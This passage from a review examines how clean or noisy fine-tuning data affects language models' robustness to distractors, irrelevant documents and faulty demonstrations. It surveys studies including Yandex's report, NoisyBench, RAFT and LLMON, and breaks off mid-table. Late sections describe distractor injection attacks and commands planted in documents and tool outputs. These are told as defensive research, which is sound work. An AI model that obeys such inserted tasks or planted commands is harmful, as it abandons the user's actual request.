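Whether a wrong label counts as context or target depends on which tokens the developer includes in the training loss. In pretraining, every token is a target. In fine-tuning, a developer can compute the loss on the final answer alone, as *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) does. A mislabelled demonstration in a training prompt is then only context, and the model learns what to answer after reading it. If the loss covers the whole prompt, training also makes the model more likely to produce the wrong label.

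### What clean contexts leave undecided

Training contexts are clean partly because of how developers make the data. An easy way to produce questions about documents is to have a model write them from the documents, which almost guarantees that each document contains the answer to its question.

Suppose every training question comes with a passage that answers it. A model could always copy the best-matching phrase from the passage. Or it could check whether the passage answers the question, copy from it if it does, and use stored knowledge if it doesn't. Both strategies give the same answers on every training prompt, so the training data do not favour either.

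Now suppose that a tenth of the passages lack the answer and that the model knows 60% of the missing answers. Copying is right 90% of the time. Checking first is right in

0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96

or 96% of cases, so training now has a reason to favour it.

Clean contexts therefore allow a model to over-rely on its examples but do not force it to. The conclusion follows only if a model tends towards the simpler strategy, or stops checking the examples, when checking brings no benefit, and only experiments can show whether this happens.

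Some training data may have the opposite effect. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) finds that few instructions in three instruction-tuning datasets depend on context supplied by the user, and hypothesizes that a model trained on such data learns to give the user's text too little weight. Adding a marker to the training examples that did depend on context improved performance on tasks that required context. The argument's first premise holds for these datasets, but mainly because they contain little context of any kind, relevant or not.

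Research on conflicts between a prompt and stored knowledge also gives some support to the second premise. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) summarises work from 2025 in which repetition, inconsistency and skew in the training data affected whether a model relied on the prompt or on its stored knowledge. Models tended to use stored knowledge for facts stored with high confidence and the prompt for unfamiliar ones.

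### Documents that do not contain the answer

The most direct evidence for the argument comes from *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report by the Russian technology company Yandex on a language model it trained from scratch. The model has 80 billion weights and uses about 3 billion of them for each token.

Yandex wanted the model to handle prompts of more than 100,000 tokens. Natural documents of that length are scarce, so the company relied heavily on synthetic data, such as questions about whole books, spreadsheets, and collections of medical or legal documents. This data improved the model's scores on standard tests of long prompts. But when the data consisted only of questions grounded in the supplied documents, the model learned to depend too much on them. Yandex considered this a risk for search applications, where much of the retrieved text is often irrelevant.

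To measure the problem, the company built a test with two conditions:

1. It chose a factual question and retrieved related documents that did not contain the answer.
2. It generated four other questions, with answers, from those documents.
3. In the condition without context, the prompt contained the four questions and answers as demonstrations, followed by the factual question.
4. In the condition with context, the same four demonstrations came with their supporting documents, and the factual question came with documents that did not answer it.

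Adding the documents lowered accuracy by 30% to 40% in relative terms. After Yandex included questions with irrelevant context in the training data, the drop shrank to 10%. If the model had answered 60% of the questions correctly without documents, it would have scored 36% to 42% with them before the change and 54% afterwards.

The documents are hard distractors, and the demonstrations make the test even harder. In all four demonstrations, the documents contain the answer, so the model has reason to expect the same for the fifth question. Part of the drop may therefore come from the model following the demonstrations, which is what in-context learning is supposed to do. Giving some demonstrations useless documents too would show how large that part is.

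Yandex does not report how large the drop was before it added any synthetic long-context data. Some drop was likely even without that data, since hard distractors in NoisyBench lowered the unweighted average scores of all seven models by 21% to 45%, and those models came from several developers and had different training data. The 30% to 40% figure alone therefore does not show that document-grounded questions caused the over-reliance.

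The fall to 10% is stronger evidence, because it followed a change in the training data. It suggests that the model could answer many of these questions from stored knowledge but had not learned when to do so. But the added training examples may have resembled the test, so the gain could be smaller with other kinds of distractor.

Yandex is reporting on its own model and doesn't give the number of questions, the absolute scores or the variation between training runs. It also doesn't say whether the new examples made the model worse at using documents that did contain the answer, which would be the obvious drawback. All of this training was part of pretraining, so the result applies to fine-tuning only by analogy.

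### Answers that always have the same form

Yandex found a second problem, with format. It had added questions and answers from its search system to the pretraining data, and the answers about age regularly included dates that nobody had asked for. An answer about the hockey player Alexander Ovechkin gave his date of birth as well as his age, and one about the film director Andrei Tarkovsky gave his dates of birth and death as well as his age at death.

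The company then asked the model how old various people were, with different demonstrations in the prompt. The table shows its answers for Mikhail Lermontov, a poet who died in 1841, and Viktor Pelevin, a living novelist.

| Demonstration | Lermontov | Pelevin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 years (1814–1841) | 63 years (born in 1962) |
| Pushkin was born in 1799 | 1814 | 63 years |
| Pushkin, 1799–1837 | 1814–1841 | 63 years |
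| Demonstrations without dates | 26 years | 63 years |

A single demonstration giving Pushkin's year of birth made the model answer "How old was Lermontov?" with "1814", his year of birth. The model made the same mistake with Turgenev and Nekrasov. The demonstration was correct, and the model gave Lermontov's age correctly when it saw no demonstrations or only demonstrations without dates.

The training answers were accurate too, but they always combined an age with dates, so the model had little opportunity to learn that the age was required and the dates were optional. When a demonstration contained only a date, the model kept the date from its usual answer and dropped the age.

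It is less clear why questions about living people were unaffected. Pushkin is dead, so the demonstration may have had more influence on questions about other dead writers, just as demonstrations with wrong labels did more harm when they were similar to the question. A demonstration about a living person's date of birth would test this, but Yandex did not try one.

Another of Yandex's examples is weaker support for the argument. The training data contained an ambiguous Russian question about crows laying eggs, with an answer that gave the number of eggs and the months when crows lay them. When Yandex asked a similarly worded question about how long incubation takes, the model gave the number of eggs. With one unrelated demonstration, about Pushkin's year of birth, it gave the breeding season, and with two it correctly answered 18 to 19 days. The model was sensitive to irrelevant demonstrations,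 but here they helped. The original error also came from an ambiguous training question, so the data was flawed rather than too clean.

To remove both effects, Yandex rewrote the training questions and answers in different styles and contexts. In its example, a statement that Peter I founded Saint Petersburg in 1703 becomes a riverboat guide's remark to tourists or an entry in an old chronicle. After training on the rewritten data, the model no longer made these mistakes on the examples tested. Yandex lists only a few, so the rewrites may have reduced the problem without eliminating it.

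Varied wording also helps models learn facts. In small experiments by Yandex, a model trained repeatedly on the original pages scored 59.5% on a set of encyclopedia questions. Training on rewrites instead raised that score by 2.3 points, and combining the original pages with rewrites and questions raised it by 6.9. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares repeating a fact in two fixed formats with presenting it through restatements, questions and implications. Models trained on the repeated sentences could recall and paraphrase the fact, but did much worse when they had to apply it or combine it with other facts. Extending the repetition to 192 training steps did not consistently improve the results.

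Neither result tests whether varied wording makes a model less distractible. Varied wording might do so indirectly, since models seem to rely on stored knowledge over the prompt when their confidence in it is high.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect uniform training formats to cause problems. In the analysis by Tong and colleagues, in-context performance depends partly on the distance between the test prompt and the pretraining prompts, and variations in format can prevent a model from identifying the task. If the training prompts all have one layout, more of the prompts users write will be far from them.

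### Relevant and irrelevant demonstrations in fine-tuning

Yandex's tests involve documents and answer formats. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) studied demonstrations directly. They fine-tuned models to produce the target for an input that came after up to five labelled demonstrations. All the demonstrations belonged to the task and had their original answers. The researchers varied only how closely the demonstrations resembled the final input.

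One version of the training data used random demonstrations and another used the most similar ones. In a third, most prompts had random demonstrations, some had similar ones, and some had one similar demonstration among random ones. In some prompts, the researchers also replaced one demonstration with a paraphrase of the final input and its correct answer.

They tested four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on translating English into four languages, turning questions into database queries, and converting requests in three languages into structured commands. They report most of the results in graphs.

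Models trained with random demonstrations learned to ignore them. In translation, their accuracy hardly rose even when the test prompt contained a demonstration very similar to the question. On those prompts, they did worse than models fine-tuned without demonstrations, which did worse than the original models.

Models trained with similar demonstrations made good use of a close match when the test prompt contained one, but were the weakest of the fine-tuned translation models when it didn't. Models trained on the mixture were among the best in both cases.

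To test for blind copying, Malu and colleagues put a paraphrase of the question among the demonstrations and then shuffled the answers so that none stayed with its own input. A model that matches inputs should give the answer now attached to the paraphrase, while one that copies blindly may give any of the others. Models trained with similar demonstrations copied those answers more than other models did, though the researchers call the increase mild. They regard the shuffled prompts as a stress test, since no real prompt would look like this.

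These results are good evidence for the second premise, because the models' reliance on demonstrations matched what training had rewarded. They also supply part of the argument's missing step by showing that a skill from pretraining can fade when fine-tuning doesn't reward it. As the models trained with random demonstrations, their use of relevant ones steadily declined. However, the skill that faded was using demonstrations, and the argument depends on the skill of ignoring them fading in the same way.

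The simplest remedy, filling the training data with irrelevant demonstrations, does not teach a model to tell useful demonstrations from useless ones. The training data needs both kinds, preferably in the same prompt.

The database task shows that the problem depends on the available data. The pool of examples was small, so the most similar demonstrations were often not very similar. Training on them was almost the same as training on random ones, and the weakness on questions without a close match disappeared. Real collections of examples may contain enough accidental variety to reduce the problem in the same way.

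The study used at most five demonstrations per prompt and did not test classification, the setting for most research on wrong labels. Every demonstration was correct, so the study does not show what a model learns from mislabelled ones.

### Is pretraining noisy enough already?

Much of the web text used in pretraining contains errors and digressions. Cheng and colleagues mention this as a reason to study noise, saying that developers collect such documents without sufficient supervision. But if pretraining already teaches a model to handle noise, clean fine-tuning data might do little harm.

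None of the studies described here measured how much useful noise web text contains. Noise is useful in this sense only when a correct continuation follows irrelevant or false text, because predicting that continuation rewards a model for ignoring what came before. A web page that states a falsehood and then repeats it rewards the model for copying.

Yandex's model is a partial test of this objection. Its pretraining data included several trillion tokens of web text, yet it still lost 30% to 40% of its accuracy when given documents that didn't contain the answer. The document-grounded questions probably belonged to the stages that extended the model's context. If so, they made up only part of those stages' 290 billion tokens, compared with 17.5 trillion in the main stage, and a small amount of late training may have outweighed a much larger amount of web text.

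That web text was fairly clean, though. Yandex selected factual pages with a series of strict filters, the last of which processed only about 5% of the original collection. It had good reason to be selective. When it added a broad selection of science and engineering pages, scores rose on engineering tests but fell elsewhere, so it narrowed the selection. Modern training sets may therefore have lost most of the noise that the objection relies on.

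Models trained on clean data are often fairly robust, as Cheng and colleagues' regression network was. This limits the conclusion that clean data leaves models unprepared but does not refute it, because clean training can leave a model less prepared than it could be even if the model copes with moderate noise.

A more serious difficulty is that the copying occurs even without instruction tuning. False induction heads appeared in GPT-J, and contextual entrainment in GPT2-XL, neither of which had been instruction-tuned, so clean fine-tuning data cannot have created the tendency. Reusing earlier words is also useful in pretraining, because a name or term that has appeared once in a document is likely to appear again.

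Fine-tuning can still strengthen or weaken the tendency. In Liu and Chu's tests, irrelevant statements harmed Llama 3.1 8B far less after instruction tuning, but in Zhang and colleagues' tests, instruction tuning made Olmo 3 more sensitive to irrelevant text. The two studies used different models and kinds of text, and neither varied how clean the tuning data were, so they don't show whether cleanliness matters.

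The third premise is the least controversial. Kang and colleagues say wrong labels are inevitable in real demonstrations, and a search engine will sometimes return pages that don't answer the question. How often such noise occurs depends on the application. A company that uses the same ten checked demonstrations in every prompt will encounter it less often than one that retrieves new examples for each question.

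### Fine-tuning on noisy instructions

In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) combined three instruction-tuning datasets, with 122,806 examples in total, and damaged the instructions in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the examples. The six kinds of damage were deleting common words such as "the", deleting other words at random, shuffling words, replacing words, inserting words and adding spelling mistakes. They left the accompanying inputs and the answers unchanged.

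They then tested each model on questions with damaged instructions. The table shows results in percent on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, with every test instruction damaged. Each prompt included three demonstrations with worked reasoning.

| Model | No fine-tuning | Clean instructions | Half damaged | All damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.9 | 50.6 | 54.8 | 53.8 |
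| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.0 | 56.5 | 56.7 | 56.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 68.1 | 70.8 | 70.6 | 70.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68.1 | 70.1 | 70.6 | 70.8 |

The results for Qwen 2.5 7B fit the argument. It scored about 67% on undamaged test instructions with or without fine-tuning. On damaged instructions, the original model's score fell by 12 points, and the score of the model tuned on clean instructions fell by 16. After tuning on half-damaged instructions, the drop was again 12 points. The noisy data therefore kept fine-tuning from making the model more fragile, but did not make it more robust than the original.

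The other three models do not fit the prediction. Clean fine-tuning improved their scores on damaged instructions, and noisy fine-tuning added less than a point more. The standard deviations over three runs were mostly between 0.4 and 1.1 points, so most of these differences are too small to interpret. The largest gain elsewhere was on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, where tuning on damaged instructions raised Llama 3.1 70B's score from 71.4% to 72.8% when every test instruction was damaged.

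The results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, are hard to believe and can't be used as evidence for or against the argument. Qwen 2.5 7B, tuned on clean instructions, scored 80.6% with no damage, 12.6% with a quarter of the instructions damaged and 44.6% with all of them damaged. More noise should not raise the score. The scores with damage are roughly proportional to the share of damaged instructions, as if only the damaged questions could earn marks, so the scoring may have been faulty.

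Training on damaged instructions did little harm to performance on ordinary prompts. On BIG-Bench Hard with undamaged instructions, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 66.8% after tuning on clean data and 67.0% after tuning on half-damaged data. In a separate experiment, Alajrami and colleagues shuffled the words of every instruction in one dataset, and Llama 3.1 8B still did about as well on the benchmark as it did after training on the originals. They attribute this to the model often being able to work out the task from the input and the answer.

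Training on damaged instructions has a limit, because no training can recover a request that the prompt no longer contains. Llama 3.1 70B, tuned on such instructions, could still pick the correct order of adjectives when the question contained spelling mistakes. It failed in an example where "correct" had been replaced with "following", which removed the information about what to look for.

A damaged instruction also differs from a distractor because the model has to reconstruct what the user meant rather than ignore an irrelevant document. Alajrami and colleagues did not test distractors or faulty demonstrations. They cite a 2023 experiment by Gu and others in which a model tuned on clean instructions was fairly robust to damaged ones when the prompt contained demonstrations, but clearly sensitive to them when it did not. Good demonstrations can evidently compensate for a poor instruction.

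### Why wrong targets are a separate matter

Noise in the answers that a model learns to give does much more harm. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* compares it with noise in the inputs. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama 2 7B on sentiment classification, question answering and English-to-French translation, after corrupting 20%, 30% or 40% of the training examples.

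In one condition, the targets were wrong. The sentiment label was reversed, the answer came from a different question, or the translation was of another sentence. In the other two, the targets were correct, but the inputs contained typing errors in about 10% of words or grammatical errors in about 15%. The table shows results with 40% of the examples corrupted. Question answering uses the F1 score, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

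| Task and model | Clean data | Wrong targets | Typing errors | Grammatical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, GPT-2 | 91.3 | 75.5 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
| Sentiment, Qwen2-0.5B | 94.4 | 57.7 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| Sentiment, Llama 2 7B | 94.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 | 93.8 |
| Question answering, Qwen2-0.5B | 68.0 | 49.7 | 69.6 | 70.6 |
| Question answering, Llama 2 7B | 85.7 | 73.9 | 83.7 | 86.5 |

Reversing 40% of the sentiment labels made Qwen2-0.5B perform little better than chance, even though the other 60% still followed the true rule. Typing and grammatical errors in 40% of the inputs made almost no difference. The paper cites a 2024 machine translation study by Zhu and others, who similarly found that wrong translations in the training data did much more harm than corrupted source sentences.

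Individual figures in this study are less reliable than the overall pattern. Llama 2 7B's question-answering score fell from 79.0 with 20% wrong targets to 52.2 with 30%, then rose to 73.9 with 40%, although more errors should not have helped. Its sentiment score was also higher with 30% of the labels reversed than with none.

All the test inputs were clean, so the results show that noisy training inputs do little harm, not that they make a model more robust. The results do answer a common and reasonable objection to the argument, that corrupted training data teach a model wrong things. This is true of wrong targets, which the argument does not recommend, but mostly untrue of mild noise in the inputs.

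Mislabelled demonstrations in training prompts fall between these cases. If the penalty applies only to the final answer, the context is noisy but the target is clean. Malu and colleagues varied the relevance of the demonstrations but kept their labels correct. Alajrami and colleagues damaged only the instructions, and Cheng and colleagues used noisy demonstration labels only to train small regression networks. None of these studies compares correct and mislabelled demonstrations in the fine-tuning data of a large language model.

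Such a comparison would also need a test with arbitrary labels, like complaint codes, because a model can do well on prompts with wrong labels by ignoring all labels.

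## Training models on prompts that contain distractors

Developers can add distractors to training prompts while keeping the target answers correct. In 2023, researchers got good results from about 1,000 such examples. But in January 2026, supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce supplied answers, lowered one model's average score by 32% to 41%, even though its training prompts contained the same types of distractor as the test. The outcome depends on what else the training set contains, where its answers come from, and how much the distractors hurt performance before training.

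### Four versions of one training example

A training example needs a question and a correct answer. The developer can add useful context, a distractor, both or neither. For example, if the question is "In what year did the Titanic sink?", the target answer is "1912" in all four cases.

| Context | Text in the prompt | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | None | Answer from stored knowledge |
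| Useful | The Titanic sank two years before the First World War began. | Use the text |
| Distractor | The Britannic, the Titanic's sister ship, sank in 1916 after hitting a mine. | Ignore the text and use stored knowledge |
| Both | Both sentences | Pick out the useful sentence |

Lee and colleagues used these four types in NoisyInstruct, a training set they built alongside NoisyBench. They call the useful text a hint. It must help without containing the answer, so the hint here mentions the war but not the year. In other training sets, the useful text is a passage that states the answer.

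Training examples without context preserve the model's ability to answer unaided. Examples with useful context train it to read the context, and examples with only a distractor train it to ignore the context. When a prompt contains both a useful sentence and a distractor, the model has to tell them apart.

We can see why the mixture matters by adding a third strategy, ignoring the passage, to the earlier comparison of copying and checking. Suppose again that the model knows 60% of the answers, every useful passage states the right answer, and every distractor states a wrong one. The table gives each strategy's percentage accuracy on training sets with one passage per prompt.

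| Share of prompts with a useful passage | Always use the passage | Always ignore it | Check whether it is useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| 50% | 50 | 60 | 80 |
| 0% | 0 | 60 | 60 |

If every passage in the training set is a distractor, a model can do as well by ignoring all passages as by checking whether each one is useful, and ignoring them is simpler. Training favors checking over always ignoring or always using the passages only when the set contains both useful passages and distractors.

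*RASTeR* (2024), a study of reasoning about time, found this kind of over-ignoring. Training Llama 3 8B only on irrelevant context cut its score on questions with relevant context from 0.644 to 0.195. Such training had no clear advantage even on questions with irrelevant context, where Gemma 1.1 7B reached 17.2% accuracy after training on irrelevant context alone and 20.0% after training on a mixture. The models trained on mixtures also had the best average accuracy. Similarly, Malu and colleagues found that models trained on random demonstrations stopped using good ones.

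If a prompt contains distractors but no useful context, and the model does not know the answer, training rewards it for answering "1912" without grounds to believe it. A developer can reduce this risk by removing questions that the model cannot answer unaided, although a question that one model can answer may be too hard for another.

### Mixing good and bad search results

Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) argue in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* that when a model receives search results, relevant passages should improve its answers and irrelevant ones should not make them worse.

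They fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on three question-answering datasets, using 1,000 questions from one and about 400 to 500 from each of the others. Some questions needed several steps, each with a new search. For every search, the training prompt contained either the top result, a low-ranked result or a passage retrieved for a different question, with equal probability, and the target was the same in all three cases.

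For questions with several steps, code-davinci-002 wrote the intermediate questions and answers. If the dataset had known intermediate answers, the researchers kept the generated ones that agreed with them. Otherwise, they kept those for which five attempts reached the same correct final answer. They also removed single-step questions that code-davinci-002 got wrong, to avoid training the smaller model to invent answers.

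They compared this mixture with two other training sets, one without passages and one with only top-ranked passages. The table shows the mixture's average advantage in percentage points when all three models received passages at test time.

| Passage in the test prompt | Advantage over training without passages | Advantage over training on top-ranked passages |
|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked | 2.7 | 0.2 |
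| Low-ranked | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Random | 2.4 | 3.2 |

Deliberately adding distractors to the training data helped mainly when the test passage was random. When the test passage was low-ranked, training only on top-ranked passages worked nearly as well, perhaps because even the top search result sometimes lacks the answer, so the training set already contained some hard distractors.

Before fine-tuning, random passages lowered accuracy by more than 10 points on average. After fine-tuning on the mixture, the model did about as well with random passages as a model that Yoran and colleagues had trained and tested without any passages. This is strong evidence of robustness, because the comparison separates resistance to distractors from the general benefit of training on the task.

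When given the top search result, a smaller model with this training outperformed a larger model without it. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google, the trained 13B model scored 45.7%, compared with 42.4% for the best version of the Llama 2 70B prompt. Without passages, the 70B model with demonstrations scored higher, at 38.4% compared with 34.1% for the trained 13B model.

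Demonstrations were also a poor substitute. When Yoran and colleagues added the most relevant passage to each demonstration, the untrained model did worse than with plain demonstrations, even though the test questions also came with passages. Its score fell by an average of more than two points with top-ranked results. Yoran and colleagues suggest that such demonstrations make a model rely too much on irrelevant context. This supports the suspicion that the demonstrations in Yandex's test, which all came with helpful documents, contributed to its model's errors.

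They also tried a filter that needs no training of the main model. A small classifier judged whether the passage supported the answer. If not, the software used the answer the model gave without the passage. This prevented most of the harm but also discarded useful passages. The researchers examined cases where the passage had helped but the classifier had found little support, and the classifier was wrong in about half of them.

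### RAFT and later versions

*RAFT* (retrieval-augmented fine-tuning; Zhang, Patil and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to document collections in specialised fields. Each training prompt contains a question and a set of retrieved documents, and the target answer quotes the relevant passage word for word and reasons from it. Quoting gives the model practice in finding the useful document as well as in answering. The paper reports consistent gains on medical questions, questions that combine several documents, and questions about software tools.

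Developers have since built RAFT examples in different ways. *An Empirical Study of Retrieval Augmented Generation with Chain-of-Thought* (2024) pairs each question with its useful documents and four distractors. If the dataset has only one document per question, the distractors are documents from other questions. GPT-3.5 writes the target answer from the useful documents, citing them in its reasoning.

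Random documents are easy to collect, but models may ignore them too readily. *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes work by Fang and colleagues that compared three kinds of irrelevant passage. Passages on the right topic that lacked the answer or contained false information misled models more than passages on unrelated topics. Training on random documents would therefore give models little practice with the harder cases.

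Another approach is to train on whatever passages the search system returns, including irrelevant ones. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026), a study of the exam for operators of US nuclear reactors, trains on each question with the four highest-ranked passages, up to 7,000 characters in total. The test prompts use the same search system and layout. Only the tokens of the target answer count towards the training loss, so the model does not learn to write the irrelevant passages.

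Training on real search results gives the model a realistic mixture of relevant and irrelevant text without anyone having to invent distractors. But the model learns patterns specific to one search system. If that system nearly always finds the right passage, the training set will contain few distractors, and a later change to the system could expose the model to errors it was not trained on.

### NoisyInstruct and a reward for finding useful text

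Lee and colleagues built NoisyInstruct from an NVIDIA training set that covers mathematics, coding, science, conversation, safety and several languages. They added random documents and random chats, along with hints and hard distractors written by a model. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to remove any hint that gave away the answer.

They then compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own responses and training makes the better ones more likely. Their version has the model answer each prompt three times and compares every response with the group:

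relative reward = reward of the response − average reward of the group

If only one of three responses is right, the rewards might be 1, 0 and 0. Subtracting their mean gives 2/3, −1/3 and −1/3. The method then scales these differences, and training with them makes the right response more likely.

A reward for the final answer alone doesn't depend on whether the model used the prompt. Suppose all three responses give the answer "1912", but only one quotes the sentence about the First World War, while the other two rely on stored knowledge. All three get a reward of 1, so every relative reward is 0 and the model learns nothing about using the prompt.

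The researchers therefore add what they call a rationale-aware reward. The model copies or paraphrases the useful text into a marked part of its reasoning, and a second model checks it against the known reference. If both rewards count equally, the three responses now earn 2, 1 and 1, so the one that found the useful text becomes more likely. The extra reward also separates responses that are all wrong, if one of them identified the useful text.

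The table shows average scores on NoisyBench. As before, each is a harmonic mean of 11 datasets.

| Model and distractor | Before training | Supervised | Reward for the answer | Reward for the answer and useful text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, random documents | 35.7 | 21.2 | 38.1 | 44.6 (corrected) |
| Qwen3-4B, random chats | 34.8 | 21.7 | 39.2 | 40.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, hard distractors | 24.6 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
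| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, random documents | 11.6 | 8.9 | 19.5 | 23.9 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, random chats | 23.0 | 17.4 | 21.6 | 26.5 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, hard distractors | 6.3 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, random documents | 45.5 | 32.1 | 46.2 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, random chats | 49.4 | 34.6 | 50.3 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, hard distractors | 41.6 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

The paper reports a harmonic mean of 55.5, which must be an error. The 11 scores have an arithmetic mean of 51.0, and a harmonic mean can never exceed the arithmetic mean. The table uses the recalculated value of 44.6, which reduces the gain over the untrained model from 55% to 25%.

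Supervised training lowered both Qwen models' average scores with every type of distractor. Rewarding the answer raised them, and also rewarding the useful text raised them further. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, though, the extra reward added only 0.2 to 2.1 points, which could easily be chance.

The results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B were mixed, partly because of the harmonic mean. With random documents, supervised training raised the plain mean from 36.2 to 41.3 but lowered the harmonic mean from 11.6 to 8.9, because a fall from 1.7 to 1.1 on the retail customer-service tasks outweighed large gains elsewhere. With hard distractors, the harmonic mean more than doubled, while the plain mean rose by only 29%, from 26.8 to 34.7. Supervised training lowered both means only with random chats, where the plain mean fell by 11 points.

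### A doubtful baseline

The untrained scores for Qwen3-4B differ between experiments, which is a more serious concern than the misprint. The model averaged 45.2 with random documents in the main NoisyBench results, but it started at 35.7 in the training experiment. The largest difference was in competition mathematics, where it scored 60.0 in one table and 18.7 in the other. The paper names the same version of the model for both experiments.

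With the main results as the baseline, the best training method would give Qwen3-4B almost no improvement. Its average score would go from 45.2 to 44.6 with random documents, from 46.5 to 40.8 with random chats, and from 32.7 to 33.4 with hard distractors. The gap between the two experiments could come from a tighter limit on reasoning length in the training experiment, since competition problems need long solutions. If every method ran under the same limit, the ranking of the methods still holds, but the gains might disappear when the model can reason for longer.

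Prompt length is less of a concern, because the gains from reinforcement learning carried over to much longer prompts. Its training prompts contained at most 4,096 tokens, while most distractors in NoisyBench exceed 12,000. Supervised training allowed longer examples, up to 8,192 tokens including the answer, so shorter prompts cannot explain its failure.

Lee and colleagues attribute the failure to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during later training. Consistent with this, Qwen3-4B's score with random documents halved on a set of hard reasoning puzzles and on graduate-level science questions. But a model that had only become more distractible would also score lower in a noisy test. Distinguishing the two explanations would require the supervised model's scores on clean prompts and, as a control, a model trained on the same answers with the distractors removed. The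 researchers do report that training with the rationale-aware reward improved scores on clean prompts, and they suggest that the clean examples in NoisyInstruct helped.

### Supervised and preference training against inserted tasks

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, got much better results from supervised training. Each of their distractors is a whole task inserted into the prompt, such as a competition mathematics problem, a coding challenge or a logic puzzle, with an instruction to solve it first. The model has to ignore the inserted task and complete the user's.

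They built the training data in several steps:

1. They took prompts from a public instruction-tuning set and inserted distractors of random types at random positions.
2. Three reasoning models, including gpt-oss-120b, answered each prompt.
3. A judge model labelled correct, undistracted responses as "chosen" and the others as "rejected".
4. They discarded prompts that all the models handled easily, then filtered the rest for quality.

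This left about 5,100 examples for supervised training and 1,500 pairs of a chosen and a rejected response for preference training. Preference training compares the new model with a frozen copy from before this stage. For each pair, it increases

margin = log(new P(chosen) / old P(chosen)) − log(new P(rejected) / old P(rejected))

The table shows accuracy in percent on MMLU-Redux, a corrected part of the MMLU exam, with inserted tasks in the prompts.

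| Model | Before training | Preference only | Supervised only | Supervised, then preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 30.2 | 30.0 | 38.5 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.7 | 14.4 | 60.7 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.5 | 4.9 | 55.8 | 57.8 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 7.2 | 7.6 | 54.5 | 55.1 |

Nearly all the improvement came from supervised training. Preference training alone changed scores by between −4.1 and +1.3 points across all four models and five benchmarks. This may be because halving the probability of the rejected response increases the margin in the formula as much as doubling the probability of the chosen one, so training can satisfy the objective without making a good response likely. A model that nearly always attempts the inserted task may first need examples of what to do instead.

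The gains were uneven across models. When the models had to judge which of two responses was better, Qwen3-8B rose from 5.8% to 57.3% after both stages of training, but R1-Distill-Llama-8B fell from 5.2% to 3.2%. On an instruction-following test, adding preference training to supervised training raised R1-Distill-Llama-8B from 18.5% to 56.6%. No other model gained more than two points from that step, so the result needs to be replicated.

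All three types of inserted task in the test also appeared in the training data. The distractors follow a few templates with an instruction to solve something "before evaluating the answers". A model could do well by learning to skip text that opens this way, but that would not help with an irrelevant document that contains no request.

### Labelling what the model should act on

*Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (Shbita, Hind and colleagues, 2026) describes LLMON, a notation developed at IBM that gives every instruction and piece of data in a prompt its own identifier. A final block then names the instruction to carry out and the data to use. In one example, the prompt contains instructions to summarise, count words and translate, together with two texts. The final block names the word-count instruction and one of the texts, so the model should ignore everything else.

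To create distractors, they added one to three competing instructions and up to three irrelevant pieces of data to ordinary examples, leaving the final block and the target answer unchanged. This produced 133,000 additional examples from 67,000 originals. They also included 130,000 examples in which a document or other data contains a planted command.

Nearly 94% of the training tokens came from ordinary conversations, document questions and tool calls, all without added distractors. Shbita and colleagues credit this large share with preserving the models' general abilities. The distractor variants made up about 1% of the tokens and the planted commands about 5%.

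They trained base models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, first with supervised training and then with several stages of reinforcement learning. They ended with preference training on about 1,000 pairs of the models' own responses to planted commands, so that the more general stages could not weaken its effect.

On a benchmark that plants commands in ordinary text, the conventionally tuned models followed 100.0% and 96.3% of the commands, while the LLMON versions followed 0.1% and 0.02%. When the commands arrived through an agent's tools, the rate fell from 99.2% to 5.6% for the smaller model and from 52.8% to 3.1% for the larger one. The smaller model's average ability did not change. The larger model's fell by 1.4 points, with a 4.5-point drop in mathematics.

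It is unclear how much the distractor variants contributed, because the comparison changes the notation, the planted commands and the final preference training at the same time. Training a version without the distractor variants would show whether they matter.

The researchers also measured attention in the smaller model when its prompts contained several instructions. In layer 28 of the LLMON version, 87% of the attention to instructions went to the right one, compared with 38% in the conventional version. Both versions received prompts in LLMON notation, which the conventional one had not been trained to read, so the difference doesn't measure distractibility alone. The measurements also don't establish that attention caused the better behaviour, as Shbita and colleagues acknowledge.

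LLMON makes the model's task easier because the final block identifies the relevant text. In a search system, nobody knows in advance which document will help. The block can point to all the retrieved documents, but the model still has to determine which of them answers the question.

### Why supervised training worked in some studies and failed in another

The four main studies differ in several ways at once.

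| Study | Distractors | Source of the target answers | Models before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoran and colleagues | Search results | Question datasets, with intermediate steps from a larger model | Llama 2 13B |
| Lee and colleagues | Documents and chats | An existing NVIDIA training set | Reasoning models |
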